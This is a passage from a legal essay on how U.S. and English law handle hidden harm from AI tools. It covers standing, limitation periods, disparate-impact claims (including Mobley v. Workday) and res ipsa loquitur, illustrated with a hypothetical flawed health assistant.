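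Beske (2026) argues in *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power* that the rule has done the opposite of what its defenders intend, by giving judges a choice that belongs to legislators. Her main example is a 2003 law against printing more than the last five digits of a card number on a receipt. The law was meant to stop identity theft before it happens, and it lets customers collect up to $1,000 for a willful violation. Receipts end up in pockets and trash cans, so the Federal Trade Commission is unlikely to learn of violations unless customers have a reason to look for them. Since *TransUnion*, nearly every federal court has turned away customers who sue under the law, because no thief has used their numbers yet.

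The majority's argument works well against the stranger in Hawaii but less well against people whose own files called them possible terrorists, since a rule that lets them sue need not let everyone else sue too. Beske notes that in the same term the justices had allowed a suit over a violated constitutional right without proof of actual damage. Her receipt example shows that the rule has bad consequences, but that alone doesn't prove the majority misread the Constitution.

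*Standing and Probabilistic Injury* accepts the injury requirement but argues that judges expect too much of it. The probability of an injury depends on how one describes the injury. After a data breach, identity theft may be unlikely, but if the harm is wrongful exposure to that risk, it has certainly happened. Article III doesn't say which description to use or how high the probability must be. The article proposes that courts ask who should make that judgment, and often look for the answer in the law under which the claimant is suing.

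The dispute matters for hidden harm because fixed statutory payments are useful when a loss is real but hard to measure. If each claimant must prove a concrete loss anyway, Congress can do less for people who cannot detect theirs, though it could still authorize bounty suits in the government's name.

### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

Data breaches are the most common test of the rule on risk. In *Kisil v. Illuminate Education* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that people whose data had been exposed more than three years earlier lacked standing to seek damages or an injunction, because no identity theft had followed. Claimants do better when there is evidence that criminals have begun to use the data. The Fourth Circuit found standing for two people whose driver's license numbers had appeared on the dark web after hackers accessed nearly 3 million numbers held by an insurer. The ruling remained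 in place after the parties settled and the Supreme Court dismissed the petition for review (Mealey's, *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit's *Salhotra v. Simpson Manufacturing Company, Inc* (2026) applied the rule to a physical product. Homeowners complained that galvanized straps in their houses could rust and fail early. The judges threw the case out for lack of standing. They found the allegations of actual failure conclusory and held that a "mere risk of future harm" could not support damages. The homeowners had not adequately alleged overpaying for the straps, and they could not get an injunction because no failure was "certainly impending". The judges also upheld sanctions against the homeowners' lawyers over an earlier complaint that omitted which products were in the houses and when they were installed. One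 judge dissented on the sanctions.

*Salhotra* is not a binding precedent, but it may encourage other defendants. Horvitz & Levy, the law firm that won the appeal, describes the decision in *Salhotra v. Simpson Strong-Tie* (2026) as the court's first use of the "mere risk" language. Two of the firm's lawyers, Caldwell and Batalden (2026), note in *Revisiting TransUnion's Underused Standing Rule, 5 Years On* that federal courts have cited *TransUnion* more than 5,000 times but have seldom used this part of the ruling. They have an interest in seeing it used more. If courts do use it more, the owner of a device that runs on a flawed model will usually have to wait until the flaw hurts her before she can sue.

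### Who has standing in the health-assistant example?

In the health-assistant example, 950,000 of the million patients stayed out of the hospital. Like the woman who got home safely ahead of the reckless driver, they faced a risk that never materialized, in their case an extra one percentage point, so they have no standing to claim damages for it. Those who paid for the assistant might argue they overpaid for a defective service, but they would need to allege this more carefully than the *Salhotra* homeowners did.

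Any of the million people who still use the assistant might seek an injunction, and only one named claimant needs standing for that. It is unclear whether an extra 1% chance of hospitalization is a "substantial" risk, because the Supreme Court has never given a figure. A judge who takes "certainly impending" literally would deny standing.

All 50,000 hospitalized patients have a concrete injury, whether or not they suspect the assistant. Their difficulty is traceability, and the Ninth Circuit's *Healy v. Milliman, Inc.* (2026) gives some idea of how a court might handle it. Milliman sells insurers reports on applicants' medical histories. James Healy was in good health, but a life insurer rejected him because his report contained another person's records, including liver disease and diabetes. He sued on behalf of a class and identified 311,226 reports with a mismatched Social Security number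 and at least one warning flag. The trial judge dismissed the class because a mismatched number did not necessarily mean the medical records were wrong.

The appeals judges agreed that every member of a class seeking damages needs evidence of standing by the summary judgment stage, when a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. But they held that circumstantial evidence is enough if a rational jury could infer from it that the class members were injured. They sent the case back without deciding whether Healy's evidence met that test.

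By analogy, a class of all 50,000 hospitalized patients would probably fail. Each patient has only a 20% chance of having been hurt by the flaw, so no rational jury could infer that it probably hurt any particular one. The reruns described earlier narrowed the group to 14,000 patients, each with a 71% chance, and a jury could infer that the flaw probably hurt each of them.

| Group | Damages | Injunction |
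|---|---|---|
| 950,000 users who stayed out of the hospital | No, unless they can show that they overpaid | Possible for current users, if an extra 1% risk is substantial |
| 50,000 hospitalized patients, with no reruns | Enough to file suit, doubtful once the judge requires evidence | Same |
| 14,000 hospitalized patients whose advice the flaw changed | Probably | Same |

The 14,000 still include 4,000 people the flaw did not hurt. In *Labcorp v. Davis*, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a damages class may include uninjured members, but dismissed the case in 2025 without deciding the question.

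A judge might also let all 50,000 claimants past the standing stage and leave the 20% figure for trial, as a question of factual cause. The claimants would probably lose either way, but a dismissal for lack of standing does not decide the merits, so they may be able to try again in a state court.

### State courts

Article III binds only federal courts, and states set their own rules on who may sue. Defendants can move many large class actions from state to federal court, but if the federal judge then finds no standing, the case normally goes back. A company that wins on standing may therefore have to defend the same claim in the state court it tried to avoid.

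How much this helps depends on the state. Beske lists rulings that depart from the federal approach, including a 2025 California decision that let a debt-collection suit proceed without concrete harm and a 2024 Massachusetts decision that did the same for a credit-reporting claim. Courts in Florida, Indiana and Missouri have relied on federal cases. In *Fausett v. Walgreen*, a suit over card digits on a receipt, the Illinois Supreme Court held in November 2025 that a speculative risk of future injury was not concrete enough. It reached that result without citing Article III cases. Beske thinks more states are moving toward the federal standard than away from it.

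The difference is modest for the hospitalized patients, because they can show bills and an illness in any court. State courts offer more to people whose statutory rights were violated but who have no visible loss.

### When the clock starts

Waiting for a risk to turn into an injury solves the standing problem, but the victim may then miss the deadline for suing. Statutes of limitations set this deadline, often at two or three years for personal injuries, to protect defendants from answering old accusations after witnesses have forgotten and records are gone. Traditionally, the clock starts when the injury happens, whether or not the victim knows about it.

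Under the discovery rule, the time limit for suing starts only when the claimant knows, or with reasonable care should know, about the injury. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a version of it in *Urie v. Thompson* (1949) for a railroad worker who had breathed silica dust for about 30 years before lung disease disabled him. If the time limit had run from his exposure to the dust, he would have lost his claim before he knew he was ill.

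States disagree about what a claimant must discover before the time limit starts. Some start it when she learns of the injury, and others only when she also has reason to know its cause. Few wait until she knows that somebody was at fault. In *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), a veteran lost some of his hearing after a government hospital treated his infected leg with the antibiotic neomycin. A doctor told him in January 1969 that the drug had very possibly caused the hearing loss, but he learned only in 1971 that the hospital should not have used it. The Supreme Court held that the two-year limit started in 1969, when he had enough information to ask whether the treatment had been careless.

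That distinction matters for AI. The health-assistant patients knew at once that they were ill, so in a state where the time limit runs from discovery of the injury alone, the discovery rule gives them no extra time to sue.

Federal statutes can be even stricter. Kevin Rotkiske learned in 2014, when a lender refused him a mortgage, that a debt collector had won a judgment against him in 2009. The collector had delivered the court papers to an address where he no longer lived. Rotkiske sued in 2015 under a law that allows one year "from the date on which the violation occurs". In *Rotkiske v. Klemm* (2019), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the year starts at the violation even if the victim discovers it later, so his time had run out four years before he learned of the judgment. The Court did not decide whether fraud by the collector would have saved the claim, because Rotkiske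 had not properly raised the point.

Regulators face deadlines too. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission accused two people at an investment firm of secretly letting a favored customer trade at other investors' expense until 2002. It sued in 2008, and the general limit for federal civil penalties is five years. The justices unanimously refused to apply the discovery rule. They said that ordinary people have no reason to look for signs that someone has cheated them, but that looking for fraud is the agency's job and it can demand documents. If the regulator also misses a hidden problem for more than five years, it may be too late to seek a penalty.

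### Concealment and absolute cut-offs

When a defendant hides its own wrongdoing, the doctrine of fraudulent concealment usually pauses the time limit for suing until the claimant discovers the facts or reasonably should have. In *Credit Suisse v. Simmonds* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the pause ends at that point even if the defendant has still not made the disclosure the law requires.

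A defendant's silence is often not enough to extend the time limit for suing. Many states require either a deliberate act of concealment or a special relationship, such as that between doctor and patient, that creates a duty to speak. If a developer's tests reveal a flaw in its AI assistant and it tells customers that the assistant passed, that would probably count as concealment. A developer that never checks for flaws has nothing to conceal, so this doctrine gives it no reason to start checking.

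A statute of repose sets an absolute deadline for suing. It typically runs from the sale of the product or the defendant's last relevant act, so it can expire before the victim discovers the harm or even before she is hurt. Many states have one for defective products, often of ten to fifteen years, and concealment does not always extend it. For software, the starting date is uncertain because developers keep changing the product. A 1994 federal law that protects makers of small aircraft from suits after 18 years starts a new period for each replacement part. A court or legislature could treat a new version of an AI model similarly.

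Congress has given victims of one kind of hidden harm more time to sue. Under a 1986 amendment to the federal law on toxic waste sites, a state's statute of limitations for injuries from hazardous substances released into the environment cannot start to run until the claimant knows or should know that the substance caused the injury. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), an electronics company had sold a contaminated site in North Carolina in 1987, and people living there learned in 2009 that their well water was polluted. Seven of the nine justices held that the amendment applied only to statutes of limitations and did not override the state's ten-year statute of repose.

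Legislatures can also reopen claims that have expired. New York used to start the time limit at exposure, which barred claims by many daughters of women who had taken the drug DES. In 1986 the state adopted a discovery rule for toxic substances and gave people harmed by DES and four other substances one year to bring expired claims. None of these laws counts bad advice from software as a toxic substance.

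### Harm found nine years later

Suppose the deployer launches the flawed assistant in January 2027. In March 2027 a patient follows its advice and ends up in the hospital. She and her doctor blame bad luck. In March 2036 researchers publish a study showing that the assistant raised hospital admissions, and she reads about it the same day. Her state gives people two years to file injury claims.

| Rule | Clock starts | Last month to sue |
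|---|---|---|
| Two years from the injury | March 2027 | March 2029 |
| Two years from discovering the injury | March 2027 | March 2029 |
| Two years from discovering the injury and its cause | March 2036 | March 2038 |
| The same, with a ten-year statute of repose | January 2027 | January 2037 |
| The same, with an eight-year statute of repose | January 2027 | January 2035 |
| One year from the violation, as in *Rotkiske* | March 2027 | March 2028 |
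| Five years for a federal penalty, as in *Gabelli* | March 2027 | March 2032 |

She can sue under only two of the rules in the table, and under one she has ten months to do so. If the deployer had concealed the flaw, she might still be able to sue after the two-year limits that run from March 2027 had expired, but perhaps not after the eight-year cut-off.

English law would treat her better. It gives personal-injury claimants three years from the date they know, or should know, that the injury was significant, that the defendant's conduct may have caused it and who the defendant is. She would have until March 2039, and a judge can allow a late claim. Negligence claims for personal injury have no final cut-off, but claims under the defective-products statute expire after ten years. The new EU Product Liability Directive also has a ten-year cut-off, extended to 25 years for injuries that are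 slow to appear, but her injury appeared at once and only its cause was hidden.

The parties could dispute the starting date in the third row. If a newspaper reported complaints about the assistant in 2033, the deployer will argue that she should have investigated then and that her time to sue ran out in 2035. A court might answer that she could not be expected to connect an old hospital stay with a news story about an app.

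She learns from the study that the assistant may have caused her illness, which is probably enough to start the two-year time limit. But the study puts the chance at only 20%. She needs the reruns to show a chance above 50%, and they require the old model and her conversation from 2027. She has to find out within the two years whether anyone kept them.

Someone else's lawsuit may have preserved her claim. Under *American Pipe* (1974), a proposed class action in federal court pauses the statute of limitations for everyone in the proposed class, including people who have never heard of the suit. A prompt class action by one suspicious patient in 2028 could therefore have preserved the claims of thousands who suspected nothing, for as long as the class claims remained pending. But in a 2017 securities case, the Supreme Court held that a proposed class action does not pause a statute of repose.

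## Disparate impact: proving harm from group statistics

The hospitalized patients in the health-assistant example would probably lose an ordinary claim, because a statistic about a million people proves little about any one of them. Discrimination law, however, allows disparate-impact claims, which challenge a neutral practice that disadvantages a legally protected group and rest mostly on group statistics. If an employer's test rejects far more women than men and has little to do with the job, the employer can be liable even if nobody meant to exclude women and none of the women suspected the test.

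Disparate treatment, the other main kind of discrimination claim, requires proof of intent. People suing over software rarely have such proof, since even the developers may not know which patterns the software has learned.

### Griggs, Wards Cove and the 1991 Act

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had allowed Black employees at a North Carolina power station to work only in the labor department, where the highest-paid jobs paid less than the lowest-paid jobs in any other department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination, took effect in July 1965. That day, the company began to require a high school diploma and two aptitude tests from new employees for jobs outside the labor department. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired earlier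 without diplomas were doing the same jobs well.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company. It accepted that the company might not have intended to discriminate, but held that Title VII also forbids requirements that exclude Black workers and do not measure ability to do the job. The workers did not have to show what would have happened to each of them without the tests.

*Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989) made disparate impact claims much harder to win. Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs at salmon canneries in Alaska, and white workers held most of the better-paid ones. Five of the nine justices held that this imbalance proved little without figures on who was qualified and available for the better jobs. They also required claimants to connect the disparity to a specific practice. The employer only had to produce evidence of a business reason,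 and the workers then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate.

Congress reversed part of that decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and shifted to the employer the burden of proving that its practice was justified. A claim now has up to three stages.

| Stage | What has to be proved | Who bears the burden of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
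| Disparity | A specific practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group | Claimant |
| Justification | The practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity | Employer |
| Alternative | A less discriminatory practice would serve the employer's needs, and the employer refuses to adopt it | Claimant |

The 1991 Act kept the requirement that a claimant identify a specific practice, unless the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis. In that case, she may challenge the whole process. An applicant could therefore argue that a model which weighs thousands of details at once is a single practice, so she need not find the detail that hurt her. The last stage, showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, may also be easier with software than with a paper test, because a developer can often train several about equally accurate models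 that select different shares of each group.

A claimant who wins a disparate impact case can recover less than one who proves intentional discrimination. The court can order the employer to change the practice and pay lost wages, but Title VII does not allow compensatory or punitive damages for disparate impact alone.

Age claims follow different rules, because Congress did not amend the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in the same way. An employer can defend itself by proving it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. The claimant cannot win by pointing to a better alternative, and the exception for inseparable processes doesn't apply.

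### Proving that the practice caused the disparity

The Supreme Court extended disparate impact to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A nonprofit that helped Black families find homes in Dallas complained that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but only 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were white.

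By five votes to four, the Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. But Justice Kennedy's majority opinion required "robust causality", meaning that a claimant must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, and a racial imbalance is not enough by itself. He worried that defendants would otherwise adopt quotas to avoid lawsuits over differences they had not created. The nonprofit then lost in the trial court in 2016 because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the pattern.

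This requirement is reasonable when many things besides the defendant's conduct could explain a disparity. If a hiring tool rejects more older applicants, perhaps fewer of them have a skill the job needs. But a claimant usually needs the defendant's data to rule that out, so a judge who demands strong proof of causation at the start of a case can end it before the claimant gets the data. Rerunning an AI tool could help, as it could with the health assistant. If the same résumés score lower when someone changes only the graduation year, the tool is using age or something close to it.

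English law requires less explanation from claimants. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants passed a test required for promotion at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could explain why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain it. They had to show only that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had failed it themselves. The employer could still justify the test or show that a particular person failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up. This approach suits opaque software well, since claimants have to show the software's effect on the group but not how it produces that effect.

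### How large a disparity has to be

Suppose a screening tool passes 60% of applicants under 40 and 45% of those over 40. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.75. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978 for race, sex and ethnicity, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline does not cover age, but the same calculation is a common rough check for adverse impact by age.

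The ratio does not take account of luck. A small employer could get a ratio of 0.75 because a few strong candidates happened to be young. Statisticians therefore compare the difference with its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance if both groups really had the same pass rate. With two groups of equal size *n* and an overall pass rate *p*, the formula is

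standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × 2/*n*).

Here *p* is 52.5%. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 15-point difference is about 6.7 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. With 50 applicants in each group, the standard error is about 10 points and the same difference is 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 13% of the time. In two cases from 1977, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard errors would make chance an unlikely explanation. In this example, the difference reaches two standard errors with about 90 applicants in each group.

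| Pass rates | Applicants per group | Ratio | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.7 |
| 60% and 45% | 50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 60% and 57% | 10,000 | 0.95 | 4.3 |

The last row shows a likely pattern for AI. A widely used tool can put a group at a small disadvantage that easily passes the four-fifths check but is almost certainly not due to chance. A court might still find a three-point difference too small to matter, though it would mean 30,000 more rejections among a million older applicants.

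### What one rejection proves

An older applicant whom the tool rejects may not know that a tool was involved. If she does, she knows only that it rejected her. Suppose she thinks the tool is equally likely to be biased, with the 60% and 45% pass rates above, or fair, passing 60% of applicants regardless of age. A biased tool would reject 55% of older applicants and a fair one 40%, so her rejection should raise her estimate that the tool is biased from 50% to only about 58%.

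Even if she proved the bias, she would not know whether it had harmed her. Of every 55 older applicants the tool rejects, 40 would have been rejected at the younger group's rate, so the bias accounts for about 27% of the rejections. In an ordinary negligence claim, that would fall well short of the required 50%, as the 20% did for the hospitalized patients. In a disparate-impact case, the group's lawyers can prove the violation first and establish who lost what later. If nobody can work out which applicants would have been hired, some courts calculate the wages the whole group lost and divide them among its members.

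Occasionally one person can detect discrimination alone. According to a lawsuit by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law, an applicant to the online tutoring company iTutorGroup applied twice with identical details except for her birth date, and got an interview only when she gave the more recent date. The company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and it settled in 2023 for $365,000. Applying twice easily exposes an age cut-off, but if age only slightly lowers an applicant's score, both applications would often get the same answer.

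### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a major test of how these rules apply to AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and got the rejection less than an hour later. He sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

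Workday first argued that it was neither an employer nor an employment agency. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. But federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had delegated the traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants to its software. By contrast, a company that sells ordinary spreadsheet software would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age, because the software plays no part in the decision.

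Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool it knows screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers knowing. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without the agent theory, then, apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. The theory is just as useful for disparate impact, since a vendor can see results across many employers while each employer sees only its own.

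Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted this outcome, but she let the disparate-impact claims continue. In an earlier case, another judge had refused to infer a disparity from one man's dismissal, calling it "a single data point". Lin thought Mobley's record was different, and compared it to more than 100 qualified applicants like him all failing to get a job with one employer.

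That comparison is generous because a hundred different people would have different résumés, while Mobley's applications presumably shared most of their strengths and weaknesses. As Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), the claimants cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 for every 100 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about one applicant in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. With a 2% chance each time, about one in eight would. The rejections, their timing and the allegations about biased training data may well have been enough for Lin, who was deciding only whether the claim was plausible enough to continue, but they would not prove a disparity at trial.

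### Finding people who do not know a tool scored them

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which is like a class action except that people must choose to join. The certification was only preliminary, and the bar for that is low, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. Its main effect is to notify potential members of the case. Lin reasoned in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the central question, whether Workday's AI disadvantages people over 40, has the same answer for all of them.

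Workday objected that notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. That figure includes applications from younger people and applications that no AI feature scored, and one person can submit hundreds. Lin rejected the objection, writing, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

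She also found that applicants had a sufficient injury to seek an injunction if the tool made them compete on unequal terms and they intended to apply through Workday again. They did not have to show that they were qualified or would have got the job, though claims for money might require more. Standing is much easier to establish here than it would be for the patients in the health-assistant example, because unequal treatment is itself the injury when applicants seek an injunction.

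It was harder to work out who belonged in the case. Applicants usually know that they applied to a company, and may remember Workday's name on the website, but they don't know whether the company had switched on the AI features. Workday did not want to reveal its customer list. Lin therefore proposed, in the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), that applicants type in the employers' names themselves. Under the final plan, set out in the court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), an outside administrator compares those names with Workday's confidential list of employers that used the AI features. Anyone with a match may join, and the lawyers then ask the employers how the software rated that person. The claimants had to pay for the notice and spread it through social media, not through Workday's platform.

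The plan allows people to join without knowing whether an AI system ever scored them, but it does not solve the problem of reaching them. Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026), the claimants' law firms, announced a deadline of March 7, 2026, and a little over 15,000 people joined. Even if only 10 million people were eligible, that is about one in 670. Anyone who missed the deadline may be too late to bring a separate claim, because a job applicant normally has only 180 or 300 days to file a charge with the EEOC.

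### Rulings in 2026

Lin decided in March 2026 that the federal age law protects job applicants as well as employees from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The appeals court for California could still reject her reading, which would end the federal age claim for all 15,000 people.

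On May 29, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the claimants access to Workday's own bias tests, holding that attorney-client privilege protected the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that the court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday's contracts leave ownership with the customers. In an earlier discovery dispute, the Northern District of California had accepted Workday's statement that it had no data on the group membership of people in the records it used to evaluate bias.

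These rulings could weaken disparate impact as a remedy for hidden harm more than any dispute over the legal standard. The claim depends on comparing groups, and here the developer runs the software while hundreds of employers own the records needed for the comparison. The claimants can seek data from each employer separately, but this is slow and expensive. The privilege ruling also gives other companies a reason to have lawyers direct their bias tests. Protecting such tests has some merit, since a company that expects to hand over every bad result may choose not to test, but it also prevents the people affected from using what the company finds.

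The claimants did better in June, when Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also let them argue that the software disadvantages people with disabilities by reacting to signs of illness such as gaps in employment, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

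In September the claimants asked to bring a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also argues that the claimants' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age because the data contained no ages. If that is right, the age claim still lacks the statistic it needs, more than three years after Mobley sued. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages.

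Workday also points out that the claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. The claimants are not a random sample of applicants, which weakens this comparison. People who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected, so their experiences with both groups of employers would look similar even if the software made rejection more likely. A proper comparison would include the applicants who got through. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

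### The federal retreat

While the case was under way, the federal government turned against the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. The EEOC had supported Mobley with a brief in 2024, but according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), it had never filed its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, even before the order.

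Other agencies have changed their rules.

| Area | Federal change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The EEOC stopped pursuing disparate-impact charges | Workers and applicants can still sue under Title VII |
| Programs with federal funding | In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules | The ban on intentional discrimination |
| Credit | Since July 2026 a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule has excluded disparate impact | Borrowers can argue in court that the bureau misread the statute |
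| Housing | In January 2026 the housing department proposed to delete its disparate-impact rules | Claims under the Fair Housing Act, as *Inclusive Communities* allows |

The administration argues that disparate impact treats almost any difference in outcomes as suspicious, and that this pushes employers toward racial balancing, which is itself discrimination. Justice Scalia made a similar point in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because hardly any Black candidates would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the firefighters who had done well. Scalia warned that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

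Defenders answer that a disparity alone does not decide a case, since an employer with a good reason for its practice wins unless there is a better alternative. They add that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and that it catches prejudice that people hide or don't notice in themselves. The worry about quotas is serious, because a company that fears lawsuits may find it cheaper to adjust its numbers than to defend its practice. But without disparate impact, people would have no discrimination claim against software that excludes a group by accident. A developer can also compare several models before using any of them on real applicants, which is less troubling than throwing out results that people have already earned.

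The credit dispute is narrower. The bureau says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the kind of wording about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in the employment and housing laws. Critics reply that congressional committees in the 1970s expected regulators to apply *Griggs* to lending, and that regulators did so for decades. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a judge could side with the critics.

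Private lawsuits cannot always replace agency enforcement. Under *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals can't sue to enforce the Title VI disparate-impact rules, so when the Justice Department repealed its own rules, private plaintiffs could not take over that work. Where individuals can sue, their claims still depend on someone suspecting a problem, unlike enforcement by regulators or testers.

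### State and city laws

Several states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). In Connecticut, since October 2026, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing out that it used an automated tool. The state's civil rights commission may consider whether the employer tested for bias, but testing does not guarantee protection. From October 2027, employers there will also have to tell people more about the tools they use, which should help with the problem the *Mobley* applicants had.

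Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, is due to start in January 2027. It appears to rely mainly on notices, explanations of unfavorable decisions and human review, although Mills describes it as keeping the reasonable-care standard. Trump had singled out the original law in a December 2025 order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

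New York City has required bias audits since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates selection ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, much as in the four-fifths example, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. However, the published results may give rejected applicants the statistic they need to sue under other laws.

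The law is in force but has done little so far. In December 2025 the state comptroller found that the city's enforcement had been ineffective. The responsible department relied on complaints and had received two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because a candidate has no reason to complain about a tool that her employer illegally failed to disclose. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

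### Harm that falls on everyone

Disparate-impact law covers only certain groups in certain settings. Federal law protects people by characteristics such as race, sex, religion, age and disability, and the main disparate-impact claims concern jobs and housing. A hiring tool that rejects people who have changed careers would be lawful unless career changes were correlated with a protected characteristic. The disability claim in *Mobley* depends on such a link between employment gaps and illness. Most chatbot conversations fall outside these settings, including those in which a shopping assistant steers someone to a worse product.

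The statistics also require knowing which group each person belongs to. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules bar lenders, with few exceptions, from asking borrowers about their race, so researchers have to estimate it from names and addresses. A tool might also treat older Black women badly without showing a clear disparity for older people, Black people or women as a whole, and a single employer may have too few applicants who are older Black women for a reliable test.

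If a harm falls equally on every group, there is no disparity to prove. The Instacart price differences were not meaningfully linked to age, race or gender, so they would not support a disparate-impact claim even if the doctrine covered groceries. Likewise, if the flawed health assistant raises hospital admissions equally in every group, comparing men with women or Black patients with white patients will not reveal the harm.

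Suppose instead that all 10,000 extra admissions occur among 200,000 patients from one ethnic group. Their hospitalization rate would be 9%, compared with 4% for everyone else, and the disparity would be obvious to anyone with the data. The patients would still have trouble bringing a disparate-impact claim. Federal law bars racial discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, but after *Sandoval* it is doubtful that patients can sue over disparate impact alone. The comparison would help them more in an ordinary negligence case. The flaw would account for 10,000 of the group's 18,000 admissions, or 56%. That would meet the more-likely-than-not standard if a court accepts this kind of evidence for factual cause.

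## Res ipsa loquitur: inferring fault from the event

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove breach as well as causation, but often only the defendant knows what went wrong. Under res ipsa loquitur, a jury may infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened, even if nobody can say exactly what the defendant did.

### A falling barrel and an injured shoulder

The phrase *res ipsa loquitur* entered negligence law in *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a Court of Exchequer case. A man was walking past a flour dealer's shop in Liverpool when a barrel fell from a window above and hit his shoulder. He remembered nothing of the blow, and none of the witnesses knew why the barrel had fallen. The trial judge threw out the claim because he saw no evidence of negligence.

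The dealer's lawyer argued that the buyer of the flour or a stranger might have been lowering the barrel, and that if the dealer's workers were lowering it, they might have been as careful as possible. All four judges ruled for the injured man. Chief Baron Pollock said that a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, and that it would be "preposterous" to make the victim call witnesses from the warehouse to prove it. If the dealer had an innocent explanation, he could offer it. Baron Bramwell added that the victim had no means of knowing what had happened, while the dealer knew and had chosen not to tell the jury.

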